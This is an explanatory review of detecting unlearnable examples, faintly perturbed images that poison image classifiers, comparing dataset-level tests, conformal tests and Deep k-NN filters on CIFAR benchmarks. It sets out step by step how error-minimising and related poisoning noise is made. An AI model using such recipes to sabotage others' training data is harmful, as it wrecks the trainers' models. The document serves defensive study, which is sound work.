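# Detecting unlearnable examples in training data: nearest-neighbour, consistency-based and influence-style filters compared

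## What are unlearnable examples, and what does it mean to detect them?

An unlearnable example is a correctly labelled training image with a small added perturbation, usually too faint to see, that stops a neural network trained on it from recognising ordinary images. The damage shows only when the trained model is used on clean images, which lack the perturbation. Anyone who trains on images gathered from the internet may want to find these poisoned images beforehand. Researchers have tried filters that compare an image with its neighbours inside a network, filters that corrupt the image and check whether the prediction changes, and filters that track how the image behaves during training.

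The idea began as a form of protection. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes a person who adds noise to photographs of their own face before posting them. If a company later scrapes the photographs and trains a face recognition model on them, the model should fail to recognise that person in ordinary pictures. The person has no access to the rest of the dataset, no control over the training and no chance to revise the noise after posting the photographs. In the paper's test, 50 of the 10,575 people in a face dataset had protected photographs. The trained model recognised clean pictures of those 50 people 16% of the time, against 86% for everyone else.

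The person adding the noise can also be a saboteur. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering*, worry about providers who perturb some of the images in a dataset before releasing it publicly. A model trained on such a mixture can reach passable accuracy, so its user has little reason to suspect that part of the data contributed almost nothing.

These two stories have left the field with a confusing vocabulary. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) surveys 187 works on keeping knowledge out of models or removing it afterwards. It calls the owner of the images the defender and the person who trains on them the adversary. In most work on filters, the defender is instead whoever trains the model and wants the poisoned images out. That usage is the natural one for detection.

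A filter works the same way whoever made the noise, but whether it defeats a protection depends on what the trainer does with the images it finds. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues explain in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) that an owner has succeeded if nobody uses the protected images. A trainer who discards them therefore gives the owner the intended result. A trainer who instead removes the noise, for instance with a generative model that redraws each picture, has broken the protection. Yu, Zheng and colleagues test this second approach. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also point out that a published image cannot change, so its noise has to withstand every method invented later.

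### How error-minimising noise works

For each training image, a classifier gives every class a probability, and a loss function measures how far these probabilities are from the correct label. Training then changes the network's weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability p given to the correct class. Its slope with respect to that class's score has size 1 − p, so when p is close to 1, the loss is near zero and the image hardly changes the weights. Huang and colleagues therefore looked for noise that lets the network reach a low loss without using the picture itself.

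Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, write the objective of this method as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here x_i is an image, y_i its label, δ_i the noise added to it, f_θ a network with weights θ, L the loss and ε the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Both minimisations reduce the same loss, hence the name "min-min". The better-known adversarial examples instead use noise chosen to raise the loss.

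Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so Huang and colleagues alternate between the two minimisations. The steps below use their settings for CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 training images.

1. Take an untrained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, as the surrogate. It stands in for the unknown network that somebody will train later.
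2. Train the surrogate for ten steps on the images with their current noise.
3. Hold the surrogate fixed and go through the images, adjusting the noise. Each adjustment computes how the loss depends on every pixel value, moves each value by ε/10 in the direction that lowers the loss, and clips the total noise to the allowed range.
4. Measure the surrogate's error on the noisy images. Stop once it is low enough (1% for noise made image by image, 10% for noise shared by a class). Otherwise return to step 2.

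Huang and colleagues insist that the training in step 2 be short, presumably because a fully trained surrogate would already classify the pictures well by their content, leaving almost no loss for the noise to reduce.

The usual bound ε is 8/255. Colour values range from 0 to 255, so the noise can change each value by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. Such a change is hard to see. For the broader class of correctly labelled poisoned images, *SAGE* (2026) cites a finding that professional inspectors struggle to identify over 86% of those that work by perturbing an image's features. Manual checking is therefore a poor substitute for a filter, even when the dataset is small enough to check.

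The noise can be sample-wise or class-wise. Sample-wise noise is different for each image, and step 3 makes 20 adjustments per image in every pass to produce it. Class-wise noise is a single pattern shared by all images of a class, built up with one adjustment per image as the procedure runs through the class. Class-wise noise takes about 10% of the time of an ordinary training run to make, compared with 60% for sample-wise noise, and Huang and colleagues needed only a fifth of the training images to make the class-wise form. It is also easier to expose, because averaging the images of a class blurs the pictures but keeps the shared pattern. One leaked pair of a clean and a poisoned image also reveals the noise for the whole class.

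Test accuracy drops sharply when every training image carries the noise. A ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 classifies about 95% of the clean test images correctly. Trained on the poisoned version, it classifies only 19.93% correctly with sample-wise noise and 16.42% with class-wise noise, while guessing would give 10%. The noise also works on networks other than the surrogate. With sample-wise noise, accuracy falls to 18.89% for ResNet-50 and 29.00% for VGG-11.

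A trainer may not notice any of this. Trainers usually test a model on a held-back part of the collected data, but if all the data came from the same poisoned source, that part carries the noise too. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) measured 99.99% accuracy on poisoned validation images and 10.02% on clean ones for sample-wise error-minimising noise.

The near-zero loss explains why Huang and colleagues chose their objective, but it does not fully explain the collapse. A freshly initialised network has as high a loss on the poisoned images as on any others, since the noise was fitted to a different network. During training, the new network learns to classify the images by their noise. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this by moving each image's noise onto another picture and testing whether a network trained on the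 unshuffled poisoned data would predict the class of the picture or that of the noise. It predicted the noise's class 48.97% of the time, while a network trained on clean data did so 9.97% of the time, which is chance level. The noise had become a shortcut, a feature that predicts the training label easily and is absent from clean test images. Every filter for unlearnable examples is in effect looking for a trace of that shortcut.

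### Other perturbations in the experiments

Once the shortcut explanation was available, researchers found that they could often skip the optimisation and build shortcuts directly.

In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made noise by drawing random points around the corners of a high-dimensional cube, one corner per class, then enlarging each coordinate into a block of pixels and scaling the result down. The noise is linearly separable, meaning that a linear classifier can sort it by class without error. Making it for all of CIFAR-10 takes less than three seconds, compared with about an hour for error-minimising noise, and it lowers test accuracy to 13.54%. Wu and colleagues' one-pixel shortcut sets a single pixel, at the same place and to the same colour, in every image of a class, and a ResNet-18 trained on the result scores 15.56%. In *Poisons that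 are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) used region noise, which covers each image with a few patches of uniform colour in a pattern fixed for each class. Four patches are enough to lower the final accuracy to 11.45%.

Two more perturbations are harder cases for the filters. The first is robust error-minimising noise, by Fu and colleagues. Adversarial training, which adds loss-raising noise to the images while the model learns, can largely undo ordinary error-minimising noise. Fu and colleagues therefore include this loss-raising noise in the objective, which becomes min-min-max, and look for a perturbation that keeps the loss low despite it. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) describes the second, autoregressive noise, in which each pixel value is a fixed linear combination of its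 neighbours, with coefficients set by the class. Generating it requires neither a surrogate network nor the rest of the dataset.

The sizes of these perturbations are measured on different scales. In the experiments of Yu, Zheng and colleagues, the two error-minimising kinds may move every pixel value by up to 8 levels. The autoregressive and synthetic separable noise each have a Euclidean length of at most 1 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, or about 4.6 levels per value if spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The one-pixel shortcut changes one pixel by any amount. Yu, Zhang and colleagues originally measured the damage done by their synthetic noise at an allowed length of 6/255 × √3072, or 1.30. The detection experiments therefore use a fainter version, which may well be harder to find.

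The perturbations tested are also dated. Yu, Zheng and colleagues tested five kinds (ordinary and robust error-minimising, autoregressive, synthetic separable and one-pixel), none newer than 2023. Zhang and colleagues list 29 error-minimising methods alone, some from 2026, and several of these perturb speech, music, video or text. How well filters detect the newer methods is mostly unknown.

### Why filters for other kinds of poisoning may not carry over

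Most of the filters tried on unlearnable examples come from work on two older threats, backdoor attacks and targeted poisoning. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small coloured square, to some training images so that the trained model gives an answer of the attacker's choosing whenever the trigger appears. The model still behaves well on images without the trigger. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants one particular test image misclassified and leaves the rest alone. Unlearnable examples differ from both because they lower accuracy on clean images in general and need no trigger at test time.

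A filter can look for a backdoor trigger because the trigger pulls a prediction away from the class that the picture shows. Yu, Zheng and colleagues note that unlearnable noise need not shift any prediction, because the noise and the picture agree on the label. Backdoor attackers also typically poison only part of the data, so a filter can treat the poisoned images as outliers. Makers of unlearnable data usually perturb everything they control, so the clean images may be the minority in a mixed dataset.

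Class-wise noise can sometimes act like a backdoor trigger. Huang and colleagues added one class's noise to clean test images from other classes and measured how often the trained network predicted the noise's class. With error-maximising (adversarial) noise on 20% of the training images, it did so more than 75% of the time. Error-minimising noise reached a similar rate only when at least 80% of the training images carried it. A backdoor filter might therefore detect class-wise noise at high poison levels, but Huang and colleagues did not run this test on sample-wise noise.

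### Two detection tasks

"Detecting unlearnable examples" can mean judging a dataset or judging each image in it.

Zhu and colleagues' tests classify a whole dataset as poisoned or clean, and they state that the tests do not assess individual images. A false positive in their paper is a clean dataset wrongly classified as poisoned, so their error counts cannot be compared with those of a filter that classifies images. Classifying the whole dataset is enough for someone deciding whether to download it, but not for someone who already has a mixture and wants to keep the clean images.

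Yu, Zheng and colleagues take up the second task. Given a dataset with N_u poisoned and N_c clean images, they want a rule that outputs 1 for every poisoned image and 0 for every clean one. They test poison ratios, N_u / (N_u + N_c), of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. These mixtures are probably more realistic than fully poisoned datasets. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) notes that experiments usually perturb the entire training set, but in practice perhaps only a portion of the data is protected. Some web users would apply the noise to their pictures, but most would not.

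The number of images a filter flags can show whether a dataset is poisoned only if we know how often the filter wrongly flags clean images. A filter that wrongly flags a quarter of clean images will flag 12,500 in a clean dataset of 50,000.

### Measuring a filter's mistakes

An image filter can go wrong in two ways, and each needs its own rate. The catch rate is the share of poisoned images that it flags, and the miss rate is one minus that. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean images that it flags. Yu, Zheng and colleagues define the same quantities in the language of biometrics, with "false rejection rate" for the miss rate and "false acceptance rate" for the false-alarm rate, and combine them into the half total error rate:

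half total error = (miss rate + false-alarm rate) / 2

A perfect filter has a half total error of 0%. A filter that flags a random fraction q of the images has a miss rate of 1 − q and a false-alarm rate of q, so its half total error is 50% whatever q is.

Plain accuracy, the share of all images sorted correctly, has no such fixed point. It depends on the poison ratio p:

accuracy = p × catch rate + (1 − p) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

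Accuracy can rank a filter that flags nothing above a useful one. In a dataset of 50,000 images with a poison ratio of 20%, 10,000 images are poisoned and 40,000 are clean. A filter that flags nothing gets all the clean images right, so its accuracy is 80%. A useful filter with a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 25% finds 9,000 of the poisoned images but wrongly flags 10,000 clean ones, so its accuracy is 78%.

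| Filter | Poison ratio | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Accuracy | Half total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 20% | 0 of 10,000 | 0 of 40,000 | 80% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 20% | 5,000 of 10,000 | 20,000 of 40,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Catches 90%, false alarms 25% | 20% | 9,000 of 10,000 | 10,000 of 40,000 | 78% | 17.5% |
| Catches 90%, false alarms 25% | 80% | 36,000 of 40,000 | 2,500 of 10,000 | 87% | 17.5% |
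| Flags everything | 80% | 40,000 of 40,000 | 10,000 of 10,000 | 80% | 50% |

Yu, Zheng and colleagues formally define the task as minimising the total number of wrongly sorted images. This is equivalent to maximising accuracy, so it has the same flaw. Their tables report both accuracy and half total error, and half total error is the better measure. Accuracy is still useful for checking whether the reported numbers are consistent, because the formula relates it to the two error rates and the poison ratio.

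Half total error can also mislead, because the trainer can end up with very different data at the same score. In the two middle rows for the useful filter, the score is 17.5% at both ratios. At a 20% ratio, 31,000 images survive the filter and 1,000 of them are poisoned, about 3%. The filter also discards 10,000 clean images, more than half of everything it flags. At an 80% ratio, 11,500 images survive and 4,000 of them are poisoned, about 35%.

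## Can a defender tell that a whole dataset has been poisoned?

A defender can usually tell that a whole dataset has been poisoned, provided that most of its images are. The noise in unlearnable examples tends to be so simple that even a very weak classifier can learn it, while the same classifier does poorly on ordinary images. A defender can therefore train a weak classifier on the suspect data and check whether it does unusually well. This test is much less reliable on mixtures of poisoned and clean images.

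### Why a weak classifier can learn the noise

A linear classifier gives each pixel value a fixed weight for every class, adds up the weighted values and picks the class with the highest total. This is too crude for photographs, since a dog can appear anywhere in the picture and in many colours. Yu, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on clean CIFAR-10 images, and it classified only 49.9% of its own training data correctly. They then trained linear classifiers on the noise alone, giving each noise pattern the label of its image. These reached 100% accuracy on four of the five sets of noise, including error-minimising noise, and 91.5% on the fifth.

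Sample-wise noise differs from image to image, but the patterns within a class still resemble each other. Zhu and colleagues compared pairs of error-minimising patterns by cosine similarity, which is 1 for patterns that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.12 within a class and 0.002 across classes. The within-class average is well above chance, since two unrelated patterns of 3,072 values would typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero.

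Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call linear separability the leading explanation for why unlearnable examples work. Its best support is the synthetic noise of Yu, Zhang and colleagues, which ruins a dataset even though they designed it only to be separable. But separability alone is not quite enough. When Yu, Zhang and colleagues drew a new random value for every pixel instead of repeating each value over a block, test accuracy stayed high under the random crops and flips that are standard in training. Separability is not strictly necessary either, since autoregressive noise works without it.

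Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, took the linear account further. They made noise using only a linear classifier as the surrogate, which took about 40 seconds for all of CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned images scored 12.77% on clean test images. They also argue that unlearnable data make deep networks behave more like linear ones. They tested this with an attack that nudges every pixel value once, in whichever direction raises the loss, because such an attack works best on nearly linear functions. When half of the training images were poisoned, a nudge of 1/255 lowered the network's accuracy by 9.6 to 25.4 percentage points more than the reduction in a network trained only on clean images. All eight kinds of noise, including autoregressive noise, had this effect. The evidence is indirect, because a network can be fragile for other reasons.

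### Training a weak classifier on the suspect data

A defender never sees the noise alone, only its sum with the picture. What matters for detection is therefore whether the poisoned images are separable. Zhu and colleagues' first test checks this directly:

1. Train a linear classifier, or a two-layer network with as many hidden units as the image has pixel values, on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Measure its accuracy on the same images.
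3. Classify the dataset as poisoned if the accuracy exceeds 70%.

High training accuracy is normally weak evidence that a dataset has been poisoned, because a deep network can memorise almost anything. Zhu and colleagues use networks of at most two layers, because a three-layer network already fits clean images too well to distinguish a clean dataset from a poisoned one.

The table gives their results, as training accuracy in per cent, for CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100. "Random" noise raises or lowers every pixel value by 8 levels, using one random pattern per class. Italics mark scores too low to flag the dataset as poisoned.

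| Training data | CIFAR-10, linear | CIFAR-10, two-layer | CIFAR-100, linear | CIFAR-100, two-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | *46.53* | *57.33* | *31.71* | *26.52* |
| Random, class-wise | 100.0 | 99.13 | 99.86 | 84.19 |
| Region, 16 patches | 99.87 | 99.98 | 98.39 | 88.72 |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 99.99 | 99.77 | 99.37 | 83.94 |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 100.0 | 99.66 | 99.96 | 84.78 |
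| Error-maximising | 82.48 | 97.52 | *37.41* | 83.34 |
| Robust error-minimising | 78.49 | 99.41 | *40.25* | 89.94 |

The two-layer network is a better choice than the linear classifier. On CIFAR-100, the linear classifier misses error-maximising and robust error-minimising noise by a wide margin, but the two-layer network detects both. The same happened on CIFAR-10 with some of the twelve other kinds of noise that Zhu and colleagues tested. On autoregressive noise, the linear classifier scored 46.96%, almost exactly its score on clean images, while the two-layer network scored 96.75%. On noise designed to defeat adversarial training, the linear classifier scored 53.37% and the two-layer network 98.94%.

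Even the linear classifier detects ordinary error-minimising noise by a wide margin. When Zhu and colleagues weakened the sample-wise version from 8/255 to 1/255, the classifier still reached 76.63% accuracy. On robust error-minimising noise at half its usual strength (4/255), it reached 69.03%, so that noise would narrowly go undetected.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, with less favourable results. They agree with Zhu and colleagues about error-minimising noise (100%) and its robust version (77.21%), but they measured only 62.40% for error-maximising noise, which would escape detection. For NTGA, a noise optimised against a mathematical approximation of very wide networks, they measured 31.48%, while Zhu and colleagues measured 97.39%. Training settings alone seem unlikely to explain a gap that large.

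### What the separability theorem proves

Zhu and colleagues back their test with a theorem about random class-wise noise. Take N images with d pixel values each, in C classes, and give each class one random pattern that moves every pixel value up or down by ε with equal probability. The poisoned dataset is then linearly separable with probability at least

$$1 - NC\left(2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/18} + e^{-d/32}\right)$$

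The proof uses the noise patterns as the weights of a linear classifier. When the classifier scores an image for its own class, the inner product of the noise with itself adds dε² to the score. For every other class, the noise adds only the chance overlap between two patterns. The clean image also adds a chance overlap to every score. If the image's overlaps all stay below dε²/3 in size and the overlaps between patterns stay below dε²/4, the correct class gets the highest score, because its score is above 2dε²/3 and every other score is below 7dε²/12. The two exponential terms bound the probability that one of these overlaps is too large.

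The theorem guarantees nothing at the scale of the experiments. CIFAR-10 has d = 3,072, N = 50,000 and C = 10, so with ε = 8/255, dε² is about 3.02. The first term in the brackets is about 1.69 and the second is negligible. Multiplying by NC = 500,000 gives a lower bound on the probability of about −845,000, which is uninformative because no probability is below zero. The proof needs the picture's overlap to stay below 1.01 for every image and class, but the overlap's standard deviation can be as large as ε√d, or 1.74. With the same number of images and classes, the bound would rise above zero only for noise of about 73/255, or for colour images of roughly 290 by 290 pixels.

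The main support at this scale is experimental. Zhu and colleagues added the random noise to CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and used the noise patterns as a classifier's weights, without any training. It classified 49,963 of the 50,000 images correctly. The 37 errors show that these weights do not quite separate the data, but a trained linear classifier reached 100.0% accuracy. The conditions in the proof are evidently stricter than necessary for a linear classifier to separate the data.

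The theorem also does not cover error-minimising noise, whose separability has only been shown experimentally. A companion theorem for region noise replaces d with the number of patches, and its bound for 16 patches is even less informative.

### Shifting the brightness

The second test uses an ordinary ResNet-18. Zhu and colleagues split the suspect data into a training part and a held-out part. They add 0.5 to every pixel value in the training part, or subtract 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. They train the network on these shifted images and test it on the unshifted held-out images. They again flag the dataset as poisoned if accuracy exceeds 70%.

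Adding the same constant to every pixel preserves the differences between pixels, and the noise pattern lies in those differences. The noise can therefore remain usable after a shift of 0.5, even though that is about 16 times the usual noise bound. The shift damages the images more than the noise, probably because of clipping. Zhu and colleagues remark that a shift of 1 would destroy the image, which implies that they cap values at 1. A shift of 0.5 would then turn every pixel in the brighter half of the range white, but the noise in the remaining pixels can still identify the class. This is an after-the-fact explanation, and Zhu and colleagues present the effect as an observation, without a proof.

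The scores for clean and poisoned data are far apart. On clean CIFAR-10, the network scored 49.08% after training with a shift of −0.5 and 42.12% with +0.5. With the six kinds of noise in the table above, it never scored below 97.85%. On CIFAR-100, the clean scores were 42.15% with −0.5 and 29.02% with +0.5, while the lowest poisoned scores were 97.56% and 76.00%. The shift has to be large, because at +0.2 the network still scored 75.69% on clean CIFAR-10, which would have raised a false alarm.

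Zhu and colleagues state in their abstract that their methods can identify all existing unlearnable examples. In their tests on 30 poisoned datasets, that holds only if the defender runs more than one test. The linear classifier missed six datasets, the two-layer network missed one, the −0.5 shift missed one and the +0.5 shift missed two. The two-layer network missed a noise designed against contrastive learning (a way of training without labels), which the −0.5 shift caught with a score of 81.31%. The −0.5 shift missed CUDA, a method that alters images by convolution, with a score of 13.62%, but the linear classifier and the two-layer network both caught it. Running the two-layer network and the −0.5 shift together would have caught all 30.

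### How much of the data has to be poisoned

The results so far all come from fully poisoned datasets, but Zhu and colleagues also tested the −0.5 shift on CIFAR-10 mixtures. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and its last row is a simple estimate for comparison.

| Noise | 100% poisoned | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, class-wise | 100.0 | 86.24 | 77.53 | *65.92* | *53.07* |
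| Region, 16 patches | 99.98 | 87.15 | 78.77 | 70.53 | *57.90* |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 97.85 | 85.06 | 73.66 | 71.59 | 70.73 |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 100.0 | 85.38 | 75.18 | *62.07* | *53.44* |
| Robust error-minimising | 99.10 | 86.71 | 73.06 | *60.92* | *51.52* |
| Mixture estimate | 100 | 89.8 | 79.6 | *69.4* | *59.2* |

The estimate assumes that the network classifies every poisoned held-out image correctly and 49% of the clean ones, which was its accuracy on the clean dataset. At a poison ratio r, its accuracy is r + (1 − r) × 0.49, which crosses 70% near r = 0.41. Treating the two groups separately is a simplification, but it has some support. Liu and colleagues found that clean and poisoned images push a network's weights in nearly perpendicular directions on average, so learning from one group hardly affects the other.

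Most of the measured scores lie a few points below the estimate. This makes sense because a mixture contains fewer clean images than a full clean dataset, so a network trained on it should do worse on clean images. The test therefore raises the alarm at a higher poisoning ratio than the estimate suggests. Interpolating between the measured ratios puts the crossing at about 39% for region noise, 47% for random noise, 52% for class-wise error-minimising noise and 55% for the robust kind. These figures fit Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that the test works once 60% of the data is poisoned.

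Sample-wise error-minimising noise doesn't fit the pattern, because its score barely falls between 60% and 20% poisoning. At 20% it is still 70.73%, just high enough to trigger an alarm. Even if the network classified every poisoned image correctly, it would need 63% accuracy on the clean images to reach that score, but its accuracy on the entirely clean dataset was only 49%. A little of this noise may make a network less sensitive to brightness, or the figure may be due to chance or an error. Without repeated runs there is no way to tell, so a defender can't rely on detecting this noise at 20%. The other four kinds all go undetected at that ratio, and three of the five go undetected at 40%.

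### Where to set the alarm

The 70% threshold works because the three datasets in the experiments, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, are all hard for weak classifiers. None of them raised a false alarm when clean, but three datasets are very few for estimating a false-alarm rate. The first test would wrongly flag MNIST, a standard clean dataset of handwritten digits, as poisoned because it is easy enough for linear classifiers to recognise roughly nine in ten of the digits.

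Clean CIFAR-10 can fall on either side of the alarm line, depending on how the network is trained. Yu, Zhang and colleagues trained a two-layer network with only 30 hidden units on it and reached 70.1%, while Zhu and colleagues reached 57.33% with 3,072 hidden units. The larger network could certainly have fitted the data better, so the difference must come from the training, probably because Zhu and colleagues used random crops and flips that made the images harder to fit.

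A defender could set the threshold just above the score for clean data, but anyone who knows how a weak classifier performs on the clean version of a dataset probably has that version. The margin can also be small. At 20% poisoning, robust error-minimising noise raised the shift test's score only from 49.08% to 51.52%.

Strong augmentation can remove the signal. Zhu and colleagues trained the two-layer network on CIFAR-10 images with random resizing, flips, colour changes and conversion to grey. It scored 27.41% on the clean images and 27.28% on those with sample-wise error-minimising noise. Region noise still stood out a little, at 35.20%. This is a minor problem for a defender who controls the training and can leave the augmentation out. It matters more if somebody has altered the images in similar ways before the defender receives them.

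A defender who correctly detects poisoning and discards the whole dataset can also lose many clean images. If 60% of a 50,000-image dataset is poisoned, discarding it loses 20,000 clean images.

### Testing against data known to be clean

A trusted clean dataset would give the defender a better basis for comparison than a fixed threshold. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) builds a test on this idea using conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible labels for an image instead of a single one. The method drops a possible label if nearly all earlier examples fit their own labels better than the image fits that one. If the examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is an error rate chosen by the user.

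The Conformal Separability Test makes two prediction sets for the same image, one from the clean data and one from the suspect data, and flags the image if the sets share no label. When the two datasets are independent and each is exchangeable, both sets contain the correct label with probability at least (1 − ε)². The probability that they share no label is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε)², or 9.75% for ε = 0.05.

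The main theorem is that an effective poisoning attack always makes the two datasets separable in this sense. This follows largely from the definition of "effective". An attack is effective on an image if the attacker's label is absent from the clean set and is the only label in the poisoned one, which makes the two sets disjoint. The definition also requires the attacker's label to differ from the correct label. Unlearnable examples keep their correct labels, so the theorem does not apply to them.

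Esfandiari and colleagues did not try the test on unlearnable examples either. They used backdoor attacks that add a small visible patch, and Witches' Brew, a targeted attack that makes faint changes to a few training images. At the highest poison rate for patches on CIFAR-10, the test missed 1.2% to 1.4% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the clean ones. For Witches' Brew, it missed 9% and wrongly flagged 3%.

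These comparisons used the original training set as the clean data and a poisoned version of the same set as the suspect data. A defender who had the whole clean set would have little need for the suspect one, and the researchers say they do not know how little clean data would be enough.

A defender with only a handful of trusted pictures can use a simpler check, which is to train a network on the suspect data and test it on those pictures. If the dataset is fully poisoned, accuracy will be close to chance, and a hundred pictures are plenty to notice that. A mixture of clean and poisoned images can pass this check too. With error-minimising noise on 80% of CIFAR-10, Yu, Zhang and colleagues still measured 86.8% accuracy on clean test images, which is low for this dataset but not low enough to cause much suspicion. To find the poison in such a mixture, a defender has to examine the images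 individually.

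## Can nearest neighbours in feature space pick out the poisoned images?

Nearest neighbours probably can't pick out the poisoned images reliably. A nearest-neighbour filter flags an image whose label differs from the labels of similar images, but unlearnable examples are correctly labelled. Deep k-NN, the best-known filter of this kind, finds nearly every poisoned image in certain targeted attacks because those images lie among images of another class in feature space. Most unlearnable examples should have neighbours from their own class, whichever network the defender uses to compare them.

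### The attacks behind Deep k-NN

Suppose that a targeted attacker wants the trained model to mistake one particular airplane for a frog. The attacker takes ordinary frog pictures and perturbs them until they resemble the airplane in feature space. Feature space is the space of a network's activations, usually in the last layer before the output, so each image is a point in it. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, write the objective of one such attack, feature collision, as

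$$x_p = \arg\min_{x}\ \|\phi(x)-\phi(x_t)\|_2^2 + \|x-x_b\|_2^2$$

Here x_p is the finished poison, x_t the airplane, x_b the original frog picture and φ the network up to its feature layer. The first term pulls the poison's features towards the airplane's, and the second keeps its pixels close to the frog's. A related attack, convex polytope, instead places several poisons around the airplane in feature space. In both cases, training a model to classify the poisons as frogs shifts its decision boundary so that the airplane falls on the frog side.

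To a human, each poison is a correctly labelled frog. In feature space, most of its neighbours are airplanes. Deep k-NN looks for this mismatch:

1. Run every training image through a feature extractor, a network that has already learned to classify images, and record its features.
2. For each image, find the k other images whose features are closest in Euclidean distance.
3. Count the labels of these neighbours and take the most common one (the plurality label).
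4. Drop the image if its own label is not the most common. An image whose label ties for first place stays.

Peri and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10. For feature collision, they made 16 sets of 50 poisons and set k to 5,000. The filter removed 799 of the 800 poisons and 0.6% of the clean images. For convex polytope, they made 102 sets of five poisons, hid each set in a collection of about 500 images and set k to 50. The filter removed all 510 poisons and 4.3% of the clean images. The half total error is therefore about 0.4% for feature collision and 2% for convex polytope.

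Even so, most of the images the filter discarded were clean. It removed 4.3% of about 500 images, or some 21 clean images for every five poisons. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), which introduces a stronger version of the polytope attack, reports a matching figure of about 26 images deleted to remove five poisons.

Two details of these experiments matter for unlearnable examples. Poisons made up only about 1% of the data in the polytope test, whereas the mixtures in the detection experiments start at 20%. In both tests, the feature extractor had learned from clean data only.

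### Choosing k

Peri and colleagues recommend a k of more than twice the number of poisons. If n poisons with the same label lie close together, each has at most n − 1 other poisons among its neighbours, which cannot form a majority when k is above 2n.

The poisons could still form a plurality if the other neighbours were split among several classes. Peri and colleagues did not see this, because the neighbourhoods in their data usually contained only two classes, the poisons' and the target's.

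The defender does not know n, but a large k works just as well against targeted attacks. In the polytope experiments, the filter's success began to level off at k = 10, twice the number of poisons, and stayed high as k grew. Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to one to two times the number of images per class, which gave the best balance between removing poisons and keeping clean images. With a smaller k, the filter may compare a poisoned image only with a small group of nearby poisons and miss the larger cluster around them. With a larger k, an image's neighbours include images from another class, so the filter starts to discard clean images. Test accuracy fell slightly when k exceeded twice the class size and sharply when it exceeded four times.

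The advice assumes classes of similar size. The filter failed more often when the target's class had less than about 70% as many images as the other classes. Peri and colleagues fixed this by duplicating images in the smaller class until the sizes matched.

*Bullseye Polytope* also shows that the filter can fail when there are many poisons. With ten poisons, it removed an average of only 6.5 at k = 10, but 9.9 at k = 22. Once the poisons outnumbered the images in the target's class, most went undetected because they could make up the majority of their own nearest neighbours.

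### Why unlearnable examples can pass the vote

The nearest neighbours of an unlearnable example are probably images of its own class, since it has no target image and is not placed among images of another class. These neighbours include other poisoned images, which share its shortcut, and clean images, which share its subject, and all of them vote for the label it already has.

The rule for choosing k does not help here. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so at a poison ratio of 60% each class has 3,000 poisoned images and k has to exceed 6,000, which is more than the whole class. The table applies the rule to each ratio, counting only the poisons in one class because poisons with different labels do not add to each other's votes. The last column assumes that the images nearest to any image are those in its own class.

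| Poison ratio | Poisoned images per class | Smallest k allowed by the rule | Neighbours that share the image's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 2,001 | 2,001 (100%) |
| 40% | 2,000 | 4,001 | 4,001 (100%) |
| 60% | 3,000 | 6,001 | 4,999 (83%) |
| 80% | 4,000 | 8,001 | 4,999 (62%) |

The image passes in every row. Raising k to 10,000, the top of the recommended range, brings in 5,001 images from other classes. If 5,000 of them came from a single class, that class would win by one vote, but it would also outvote the label of a clean image in the same position.

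The filter has a slightly better chance if the poisoned images of a class form a cluster separate from the clean ones. At a 60% ratio, each poisoned image then has 2,999 other poisoned images nearby, and another class must supply at least 3,000 neighbours to outvote them. If the nine other classes were spread evenly around the cluster, that would take a k of about 30,000. Poisoned images can therefore remain the largest group among the neighbours long after they stop being a majority, which is harmless in the targeted attacks but a serious problem here.

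### An extractor trained on the suspect data

A defender who has only the suspect dataset may have to train the feature extractor on it. Such a network learns the shortcut to varying degrees. When noise from one image was added to a picture from another class, Wu and colleagues' network predicted the class the noise came from about half the time, while Zhu and colleagues report that theirs always did.

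The features also contain little information about the pictures. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues took networks trained on sample-wise error-minimising noise and retrained only the last layer, to test whether the features were still useful for clean images. The features were no better than those of a randomly initialised network, which gave about 40% accuracy.

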